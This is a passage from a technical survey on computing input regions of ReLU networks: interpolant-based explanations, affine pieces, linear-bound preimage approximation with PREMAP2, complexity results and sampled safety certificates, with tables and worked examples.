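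Reduction didn't scale to the larger networks. Each dataset had a total time limit of two hours, or 144 seconds per sample when there were 50 samples. On the obesity dataset, computing the ordinary core finished but removed only a few terms, and computing the irreducible core timed out. On the digits dataset, even computing the ordinary core timed out for every variant except "stronger", where it removed nothing.

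Focusing on two inputs with *Capture* made reduction faster. Computing the ordinary core then took 1.15 seconds on the obesity data instead of 35.3, and it finished in 47 seconds on the digits, though it left 835 terms. In the chosen two-dimensional slice of the heart-attack data, an irreducible core after *Capture* gave a larger region than one after *Generalize* for 65% to 89% of samples, depending on the pair of inputs. For most of the remaining samples, the two regions overlapped without either containing the other.

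In one captured relation, the network predicts high risk as age increases and blood pressure decreases. Labbaf and colleagues say that some of the relations resemble real-world phenomena, but doctors normally associate heart attacks with *high* blood pressure. The formula proves how this network classifies patients who match the sample in the other 11 measurements, but not that the network is right. Surprising relations like this one may be the most useful thing an explanation can reveal.

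### One solver call instead of forty

The usual way to compute an abductive explanation is to free the inputs one at a time. After each change, a verifier checks whether the class is still guaranteed, and if it isn't, the input returns to its fixed value. This takes one verifier call per input. The survey by Kolárik and colleagues also describes a binary search over groups of inputs, which needs fewer calls when few inputs have to stay fixed.

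The result depends on the order in which inputs are freed. In the three-input example, freeing x2 first leads to "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3", while freeing x1 first leads to "x2 = 1 and x3 = 3". Interval explanations also depend on the order because they start from an abductive explanation and widen one range at a time. If we start from "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3" and widen x1 first, we get a box with x1 ≥ 1/6 and x3 ≥ 3, which covers 24% of the cube. Widening x3 first gives x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2, which covers 38%.

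Labbaf and colleagues compared these methods with "weak" interpolants on the heart-attack network.

| Method | Relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Generalize from the sample | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Generalize from the abductive explanation | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Generalize from the interval explanation | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

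The single call in the last two rows evidently excludes the calls needed to compute the starting region. Interpolation made about one-fortieth as many calls as the interval method but was about 13 times as fast, because each of the interval method's calls took only about 0.013 seconds. The published interval algorithm had been implemented only for decision trees, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own version for networks as the baseline, using the verifier Marabou and a strict limit on the number of attempts to widen each range.

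Interpolation loses its speed advantage if the user wants a short formula. An interval explanation with about nine terms takes half a second to compute. Making an interpolant that short requires an irreducible core, which takes 8 seconds or more. Intervals would be sensible for a quick summary, and interpolants when the relationships between inputs matter.

The two approaches also scale differently. Labbaf and colleagues compared *Generalize* with VeriX, a tool that computes abductive explanations for images with one verification query per pixel. As they enlarged the MNIST images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, VeriX's running time rose steeply, while that of *Generalize* stayed fairly stable. When they increased the hidden layers from one to four, *Generalize* slowed down more than VeriX, probably because OpenSMT2 has no optimisations for neural networks. *Generalize* can't simply switch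 to a faster verifier. According to USI's documentation, SpEXplAIn can use Marabou for interval-like explanations, but Marabou supports neither interpolation nor unsatisfiable cores.

### Measuring the size of a region

The share of relaxed inputs is a poor measure of how much of the input space an explanation covers. An input counts as relaxed whether it can move by a thousandth or across its whole range. A region with even one fixed input also has zero volume, however far the other inputs can move.

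Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, in *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (2026), estimated volumes by sampling random points from the heart-attack network's input space and counting how many fell in each explanation's region. On average, "weak" explanations covered 0.35% of the space, "mid" explanations 0.034% and "strong" ones 0.00077%. "Weak" and "mid" explanations both relax every input, but the "weak" ones covered about ten times as much space. Many "strong" regions had zero volume because they fix at least one input.

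Small percentages are normal with 13 inputs, since a box that spans 65% of every input's range covers only about 0.4% of the space. Small volumes are also hard to measure by random sampling. A million random points would hit an average "strong" region only about eight times, and even for "mid" regions, reducing the error to 1% took ten million points and 97 seconds.

Projecting a region onto two dimensions for a plot can make it look larger than it is, because the projection marks every pair of values that occurs anywhere in the region. In the three-input example, the projection of x2 ≤ x1 + x3 onto x1 and x2 fills the entire square, although the region covers only 83% of the cube. The projection includes x1 = 0 and x2 = 4, where the formula holds only if x3 is 4. For most values of x3, the network assigns this pair to class 2. The effect is stronger with 13 inputs, and in the paper's examples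 the projections of "weaker" explanations covered the whole plot.

A slice fixes all but two inputs at the sample's values and shows which values of the remaining two lie in the region. It can be compared directly with the decision boundary, but it gives no information about other values of the fixed inputs. Over two-dimensional snapshots of all pairs of inputs, Leopardi and colleagues found average areas of 49% for "weak", 34% for "mid" and 0 for "strong". The zero makes sense if these snapshots are slices, because the sample lies on the boundary of every half-space that defines a "strong" region, which may leave little or no room around it in a given plane.

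A solver can check exactly whether one region contains another, but often neither contains the other. For example, the box "x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 2" contains the point (1, 1, 2), which lies outside the prism x1 + x3 ≥ 4, and the prism contains (4, 1, 0), which lies outside the box. Labbaf and colleagues consistently found that interval explanations and interpolants computed from the same sample overlapped without either containing the other. They can therefore claim that *Generalize* enlarges an interval explanation it starts from, but not that an interpolant computed directly from the sample contains the interval explanation.

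The order of the five variants holds only when they use the same proof. For example, the "strong" region from one proof, x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 3, contains (3, 0, 0), but the "weak" region from the other, x1 + x3 ≥ 4, does not. Reduction can also break the order, so a reduced "strong" explanation often can't be ranked against an unreduced "weak" one.

Leopardi and colleagues also extract simpler objects from the regions. They find an approximately longest line segment inside a region by trying random pairs of points on the region's surface. For one patient, with all ranges scaled to run from 0 to 1, the segment gives the relation "cholesterol = 0.24 − 0.096 · age" for ages from 0.3 to 1. Every point on the segment has a guaranteed class, but the segment is only a thin part of the region, and its direction means little when the region is roughly round. For digits, they extract the darkest image that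 still satisfies the explanation, which shows how many bright pixels the guarantee requires. The "strong" images look more like clean digits than the "weak" ones, and the paper gives this as a reason to prefer "strong" for images. The reason seems doubtful, because images from a region that hardly extends beyond the sample will resemble the sample anyway.

### Deeper networks and larger images

In July 2026, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues presented the method at a workshop on Craig interpolation in *Using Craig Interpolation for Explanation of Neural Networks (Abstract)*, which contained no new measurements. In September, Kolárik and colleagues reported new results. They used the phases that the ReLUs have at the sample to address the slowdown on deep networks, and compared four configurations.

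- *Direct* is the original encoding.
- *Guide-all* tells the solver to try each ReLU's phase at the sample first, layer by layer. The solver can still try the other phase, so the guarantee doesn't change.
- *Fix-all* applies the phase-fixing encoding described earlier to every ReLU.
- *Hybrid* searches for a slightly altered input that the network classifies differently. It leaves the ReLUs that switch between the two inputs free and fixes the rest.

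Fixing both ReLUs in the three-input example adds the conditions 2·x1 + x3 > 0 and x2 ≤ x1 + x3. The network predicts class 1 wherever these conditions hold, so the solver has no cases left to examine.

The experiments covered 100 samples from each of five datasets. These included the medical data, MNIST, and two sets of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values per image, CIFAR10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer and up to 14 layers for images or 8 for medical data. With limits of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation, *Direct* timed out on every network with more than four layers, and on some datasets it timed out with fewer. *Guide-all* handled deeper networks even though it encodes the whole network. *Fix-all* was fastest on the medical data and traffic signs but timed out on deeper MNIST and CIFAR10 networks, which the paper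 attributes to a weakness in OpenSMT's simplex procedure. *Hybrid* avoided this problem and was usually the fastest or second fastest.

Restricting the network to fixed phases enlarged the "strong" explanations in these tests. On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every "strong" explanation from *Guide-all* lay inside the corresponding one from *Fix-all*. The pattern in the formula sizes suggests that the original proofs may already rule out the opposite phase of every ReLU, in which case their explanations were confined to the sample's phases even without fixing them. "Strong" interpolation also moves each phase boundary inwards until it touches the sample, while *Fix-all* leaves the boundaries where the ReLUs switch. For the weaker variants, the comparison often had no clear winner, although *Fix-all* also covered more in a few plots of "weak" explanations.

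The new configurations generally outperformed VeriX except on the heart-attack data, and most clearly on images. The comparison leaves out VeriX's successor, VeriX+, because Kolárik and colleagues couldn't get it to run on most of the benchmarks. With 200 neurons per layer, more methods timed out, and only some could explain networks of every depth. All the networks were fully connected, whereas practical image classifiers normally use convolutional layers. The group expects the method to extend to convolutional layers without theoretical changes but hasn't tested this.

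These formulas can also be much larger than VeriX explanations, taking up tens or even hundreds of megabytes instead of a few kilobytes. A program can still extract a representative image from one within seconds, but a person can't read the formula itself.

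## Computing the same input regions without interpolants

Other methods describe the inputs that lead to a chosen output without computing an interpolant. They divide the input region into pieces on which the network is linear, bound the network's output with linear functions, or sample inputs and collect boxes. They solve nearly the same problem as the layer-by-layer method and the explanation tools, so comparing the two groups helps show what interpolation adds.

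### Cutting a slice into affine pieces

A ReLU network is affine on any part of the input space where every ReLU keeps its phase, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application to Understanding, Verifying, and Patching Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) lists these parts explicitly. It represents a network as pairs (P1, F1), …, (Pn, Fn), where the convex polytopes Pi cover the input region and Fi is the affine function that the network computes on Pi. The paper's algorithm handles two-dimensional regions, so a network with more inputs has to be studied one slice at a time.

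The algorithm starts with the region as a single polygon, stored as a list of corners, and works through the layers. For each ReLU, it computes the weighted sum at every corner. If the sums all have the same sign, the ReLU has one phase on the whole polygon. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the two points on the polygon's edges where the sum is zero and cuts the polygon along the line between them.

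For the two-ReLU network with h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), this produces the four triangles found earlier. On each triangle, a condition on the output becomes a linear condition on the inputs, which gives the exact preimage piece by piece. For the target h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5, the pieces are as follows.

| Triangle | h1 + h2 | Part in the preimage | Share of the input square |
|---|---|---|---|
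| both inactive | 0 | none | 0% |
| only h1 active | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 6.25% |
| only h2 active | x1 − x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.5 | 6.25% |
| both active | 2·x1 − 1 | x1 ≥ 0.75 | 18.75% |

The exact preimage covers 31.25% of the square. The interpolant computed earlier for the same target, "x1 + x2 ≥ 1.2 or x1 − x2 ≥ 0.2", covers 55% but is shorter.

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the method to ACAS Xu, a network that advises an aircraft which way to turn to avoid an intruder. It has five inputs and, by their account, five hidden layers of 50 neurons. They fixed the heading and both speeds and varied the intruder's position. On each of eight such slices, the network had about 31,000 to 39,000 pieces, which took 10 to 13 seconds to compute. The plots showed a band of intruder positions behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

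The pieces also help to correct such errors. An affine function satisfies a linear condition on a whole polygon if it does so at the corners. Sotoudeh and Thakur modified the network so that changing certain weights does not move the pieces. They could then search for better values of those weights by checking only the corners, and changing five weights removed the band.

### Following the pieces through time

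The same pieces also give the exact image of the whole region. An affine function maps a polygon to the polygon spanned by the images of its corners, so this image is a union of polygons. If the environment's step is affine too, the method can follow a controlled system from one step to the next and check each new set of states against the bad states.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this on three controllers with two state variables each, replacing the smooth tanh activations with a piecewise-linear version. In the pendulum task, the angle and angular velocity both start between −0.35 and 0.35, and a run fails if either leaves the range from −0.5 to 0.5. They compared the method with Reluplex, an SMT solver built for ReLU networks, with a one-hour limit.

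| Controller | Steps checked with affine pieces | Steps checked with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51 (failure found) | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum search ended after about 30 minutes, when it found a run that fails at step 51. A check limited to 50 steps would have found no failure in this controller.

Computing affine pieces handled more steps than Reluplex because each step starts from the polygons computed in the previous one. Reluplex needs a separate query for every number of steps and repeats its earlier work each time. Interpolation-based model checking avoids this repetition by keeping a set of states between queries.

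If all the new polygons lie inside the starting set, the starting set is an inductive invariant and the proof covers any number of steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur mention this case, but their reported results cover fixed numbers of steps. Like the strongest interpolants, exact images never yield an inductive invariant for the clipped controller that starts between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Bounding the output from both sides

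For comparison, Sotoudeh and Thakur also computed regions for ACAS Xu with DeepPoly, a tool that bounds a network's outputs by linear functions. Even with each slice cut into 10,000 parts, these regions were less precise than the exact ones and took more than ten times as long to compute. But DeepPoly was designed for yes-or-no questions about small regions, and later methods have adapted linear bounds to preimages. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster successor to PREMAP.

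Take a ReLU whose weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. Its output satisfies

α·z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line is the top of Ehlers' triangle. Write the output condition as g(x) ≥ 0, where g is a weighted sum of the network's outputs plus a constant. The method works backwards from g and replaces each activation with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on g, it uses the upper line where the activation's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative, and for a lower bound it does the opposite. This leaves two affine functions of the inputs with

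L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x).

If L(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 all belong to the preimage and form an underapproximation of it. If x belongs to the preimage, then g(x) ≥ 0 and therefore U(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs with U(x) ≥ 0 form an overapproximation. If the target has several inequalities, each contributes a half-space, and the region is their intersection.

In the two-ReLU example, g is h1 + h2 − 0.5 and both weighted sums range from −1 to 1. With α = 1 for both ReLUs, L is 2·x1 − 1.5, which gives the underapproximation x1 ≥ 0.75. The upper lines give U = x1, so the overapproximation is x1 ≥ 0, which covers the entire square.

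Splitting the domain tightens both approximations. Suppose we split on the phase of h2, which is exactly 0 where x1 < x2 and x1 − x2 elsewhere. Then only h1 still needs approximate lines. Where x1 < x2, the underapproximation becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and the overapproximation becomes x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Elsewhere, the underapproximation becomes x1 ≥ 0.75 and the overapproximation becomes 3·x1 − x2 ≥ 1.

| ReLUs split | Underapproximation, relative to the exact area | Overapproximation, relative to the exact area |
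|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| h2 | 0.90 | 2.13 |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 |

After both splits, we get the four exact triangles again. Linear bounds thus let the search stop before it lists every piece. Splitting the input range also helps, because it narrows the range of each weighted sum. For x1 ≤ 0.5, both sums are at most 0.5, and the overapproximation in that half shrinks to x1 ≥ 0.25. With many inputs this takes too many splits, so PREMAP2 splits on ReLUs instead.

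PREMAP2 always splits the part of the domain with the largest estimated gap between the approximation and the preimage. It chooses which ReLU to split on mainly by how much error the ReLU's two lines cause, whereas PREMAP looked for a ReLU that divided the sampled inputs evenly. The user can stop the search at any time and still have a valid approximation.

The inclusions are proved, but PREMAP2 estimates the coverage figures from random samples because measuring these volumes exactly is too hard. With its default of 2,000 samples, the 90% confidence intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

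### Coverage and running times

Björklund and colleagues first compared the two versions on five small control networks. The table gives the share of the preimage that the underapproximation covered within ten minutes.

| Task | PREMAP: coverage | PREMAP: seconds | PREMAP2: coverage | PREMAP2: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 92% | 0.9 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 91% | 3.9 | 96% | 0.8 |
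| Lunar lander | 49% | 600 | 75% | 30 |
| Cart-pole | 27% | 600 | 78% | 21 |
| Formation flight | 0% | 600 | 47% | 596 |

The target was 90% for the first two tasks and 75% for the rest. Overapproximations were easier to compute. For the cart-pole, PREMAP2 computed one in 3.1 seconds, with an estimated volume 1.24 times that of the preimage. Both versions had to split on ReLUs, although input splitting might have suited the cart-pole and formation tasks better, so the comparison may understate what PREMAP can do.

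The larger test uses traffic signs partly covered by a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, which may take any colours. One network has three fully connected layers of 300 ReLUs, and the other is convolutional, with 28,800 ReLUs in its first layer. Some cases needed no splitting with any method. Of the rest, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes on 79% for the fully connected network and 68% for the convolutional one. PREMAP did so on 32% and 30%, and ProbSpec, which splits only inputs, on 4% and 5%.

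The convolutional result is impressive, but the problem is easier than the number of ReLUs makes it seem. Each first-layer neuron takes input from a 3 × 3 pixel window, so a 6 × 6 patch can affect at most 2,048 of the 28,800 first-layer neurons, and the rest keep fixed values. The patch has at most 108 free input values, out of 3,072 in the image.

### Why the exact preimage is hard to compute

Deciding whether any input reaches a target is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Describing all such inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves that counting them is #P-complete when the inputs come from a finite grid. The class #P consists of counting problems in which each candidate solution can be checked quickly, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a propositional formula with three literals per clause.

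A network can encode this problem by representing each true-or-false variable as an input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this neuron outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each input x also contributes the term x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. None of these terms can be negative, so their sum is zero exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds.

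The preimage of "the sum is 0" therefore contains one point for each satisfying assignment. An algorithm that lists this preimage efficiently enough to count its points could solve every problem in #P. The one-to-one match matters because the counting version of an NP-complete problem isn't automatically #P-complete. Marzari and colleagues obtain this match from an existing proof that verification is NP-complete.

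The result concerns the worst case and applies to an explicit description of the preimage. The formula "x is permitted and the network maps x into the target" is exact and easy to write, but it doesn't directly give a count or a volume. Computing an interpolant doesn't require solving the counting problem, although refuting A and B together can still take exponential time.

Computing a network's affine pieces remains practical when only two inputs vary. Sotoudeh and Thakur count 250 ReLUs in ACAS Xu, which allow 2^250 combinations of phases, but fewer than 40,000 pieces occurred on any two-dimensional slice tested.

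### Boxes that are probably right

If certainty takes too much computation, one can settle for a high probability. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) does this with RF-ProVe, which runs the network on random inputs and trains a set of decision trees to predict which inputs reach the target. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every sample reached the target and tests them on new samples.

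If less than a fraction R of a box belongs to the preimage, the probability that n new independent samples from the box all fall in the preimage is below R^n. RF-ProVe sets n = ln δ / ln R to keep this probability at or below δ. With R = 99% and δ = 1%, 459 samples are enough, however many inputs the network has.

The accepted boxes may still contain some wrong inputs. The bound applies to each box separately, so testing many boxes increases the chance that a bad one passes. The algorithm also skips the new test for boxes that already contain n training samples. Those samples helped to choose the box, so they don't provide the independent evidence that the calculation requires.

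### Enumerating violations to train a safety certificate

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro et al., October 2026) uses a similar enumeration in a setting where mistakes in the boxes do no lasting harm. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis assigns each state of a controlled system a value equal to the worst violation of the safety limits on the run from that state. States with a value of at most 0 are safe. Computing this value exactly becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows, so Clement and colleagues train a network V to approximate it.

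Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that the state x is within the safety limits, and let f(x) be the next state under a fixed backup controller. The certificate V must satisfy two conditions for every state x:

1. if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0;
2. if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The states with V(x) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant for any run that starts among them.

The method enumerates the states that violate a condition, which are those with V(x) ≤ 0 and either h(x) > 0 or V(f(x)) > 0. Decision trees produce boxes that should cover a chosen share of these states with a stated probability. The training procedure samples states from the boxes, checks each one directly against the two conditions, and corrects V on the violations. Harmless states in a box only waste samples. When sampling finds no new violations for a while, a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) verifier checks all states and either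 certifies V or returns another violation.

The final certificate is therefore a proof, with no allowance for sampling error, but it covers learned ReLU-network models of the dynamics and of h. It holds for the real system only if the learned dynamics are exact wherever V(x) ≤ 0. Clement and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that a safety margin could account for modelling errors, but they don't include one.

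They compared the method with one that finds individual violations by gradient search and uses the same verifier. "Certified" in the table is the share of safe states that the certificate covers, estimated by simulating 100 steps from random states. The figures are averages over three random starts.

| Task | State variables | Gradient search: certified | Gradient search: seconds | Enumeration: certified | Enumeration: seconds |
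|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 219 | 97.4% | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 5,793 | 94.6% | 1,287 |
| Model race car | 4 | none | timeout | 61.6% | 1,729 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 8,326 | 45.0% | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 7,955 | 69.9% | 1,732 |

Enumeration was faster on every task, but clearly enlarged the certified region only for the robot arm and the race car. The cart-pole's violations have curved boundaries, which boxes fit badly. Gradient search times vary so much between random starts that averages over three runs are only rough guides. Replacing the boxes with uniform random samples gave no certificate for the robot arm within 5,000 rounds of training, while enumeration produced one in about 2,100, so the boxes contribute something.

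The certificate can also be used to check another controller's actions. Before each action, a filter computes the next state and switches to the backup controller if V would be positive there. In five simulated drives around obstacles, the race car crashed every time without the filter, four times under the backup controller alone, and never with the filter. The proof does not fully explain this success, because the verified model assumes a corridor of constant width and the filter also brakes when the predicted state leaves the certified set, which should never happen under the proof's assumptions.

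### How the methods compare

The table compares these methods with the two main uses of interpolants on ReLU networks. The network sizes are from the largest tests with reported sizes and are not theoretical limits.

| Method | Form of the region | Guarantee | Network size | Extracts a solver proof? | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise interpolants (Dathathri and colleagues) | union of a few polytopes | contains the preimage, or lies inside it | 80 ReLUs, 2 inputs | no | robustness checks, physics queries, monitoring |
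| Interpolants from proofs (Kolárik and colleagues) | formula over the inputs, often very long | lies inside the class | 14 layers of 50 ReLUs, 3,072 inputs | yes | explanations |
| Affine pieces (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | thousands of polygons | exact, apart from rounding | 250 ReLUs, 2 free inputs | no | next time step, correcting weights |
| Linear bounds (Björklund and colleagues) | one polytope per part of the domain | inclusion proved, coverage estimated | over 30,000 ReLUs, up to 108 free inputs | no | estimating how often a property holds |
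| Sampled boxes (Clement and colleagues) | union of boxes | coverage with a stated probability | certificate with 128 ReLUs, 2 state variables | no | training samples |

Linear bounds and Farkas interpolants are both derived by adding up inequalities with non-negative weights. In the two-ReLU example, adding h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2, h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 and h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 gives the overapproximation x1 ≥ 0. Interpolation gets the weights from a contradiction with a second formula B, while PREMAP2 tunes its lines to match the volume of the preimage.

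Suppose we later want to check whether any input with x1 ≤ 0.2 reaches the target. With this condition as B, the exact cases give the interpolant x1 ≥ 0.5, which shows that no such input does and leaves out the rest of the preimage's shape. The linear bound computed without splitting the input range, x1 ≥ 0, can't rule these inputs out, but the bound after one split, x1 ≥ 0.25, can. Computing the interpolant required refuting every ReLU case, which is easy with two ReLUs but may be infeasible with hundreds.

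No study appears to have compared interpolants with any of these alternatives under the same conditions. Björklund and colleagues cite the layer-wise method but don't run it. Marzari and colleagues call it a seminal result in their paper on RF-ProVe, but they chose PREMAP and an earlier sampling method as their baselines.

The closest indirect comparison involves networks with two inputs. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds on an ordinary processor to cover 90% of a preimage, whereas the layer-wise method's timing tests reached thousands of seconds on networks with at most 80 ReLUs. The tasks and computers differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

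On the cart-pole, the layer-wise method took under five minutes per action and PREMAP2 took seconds, but the networks and input ranges were different. The interpolant for "left" consists of two half-spaces, while PREMAP2 needed about ten parts for its overapproximation. The interpolant is therefore easier to read and to pass to a solver such as dReal, but it may be less accurate as a result of being shorter.
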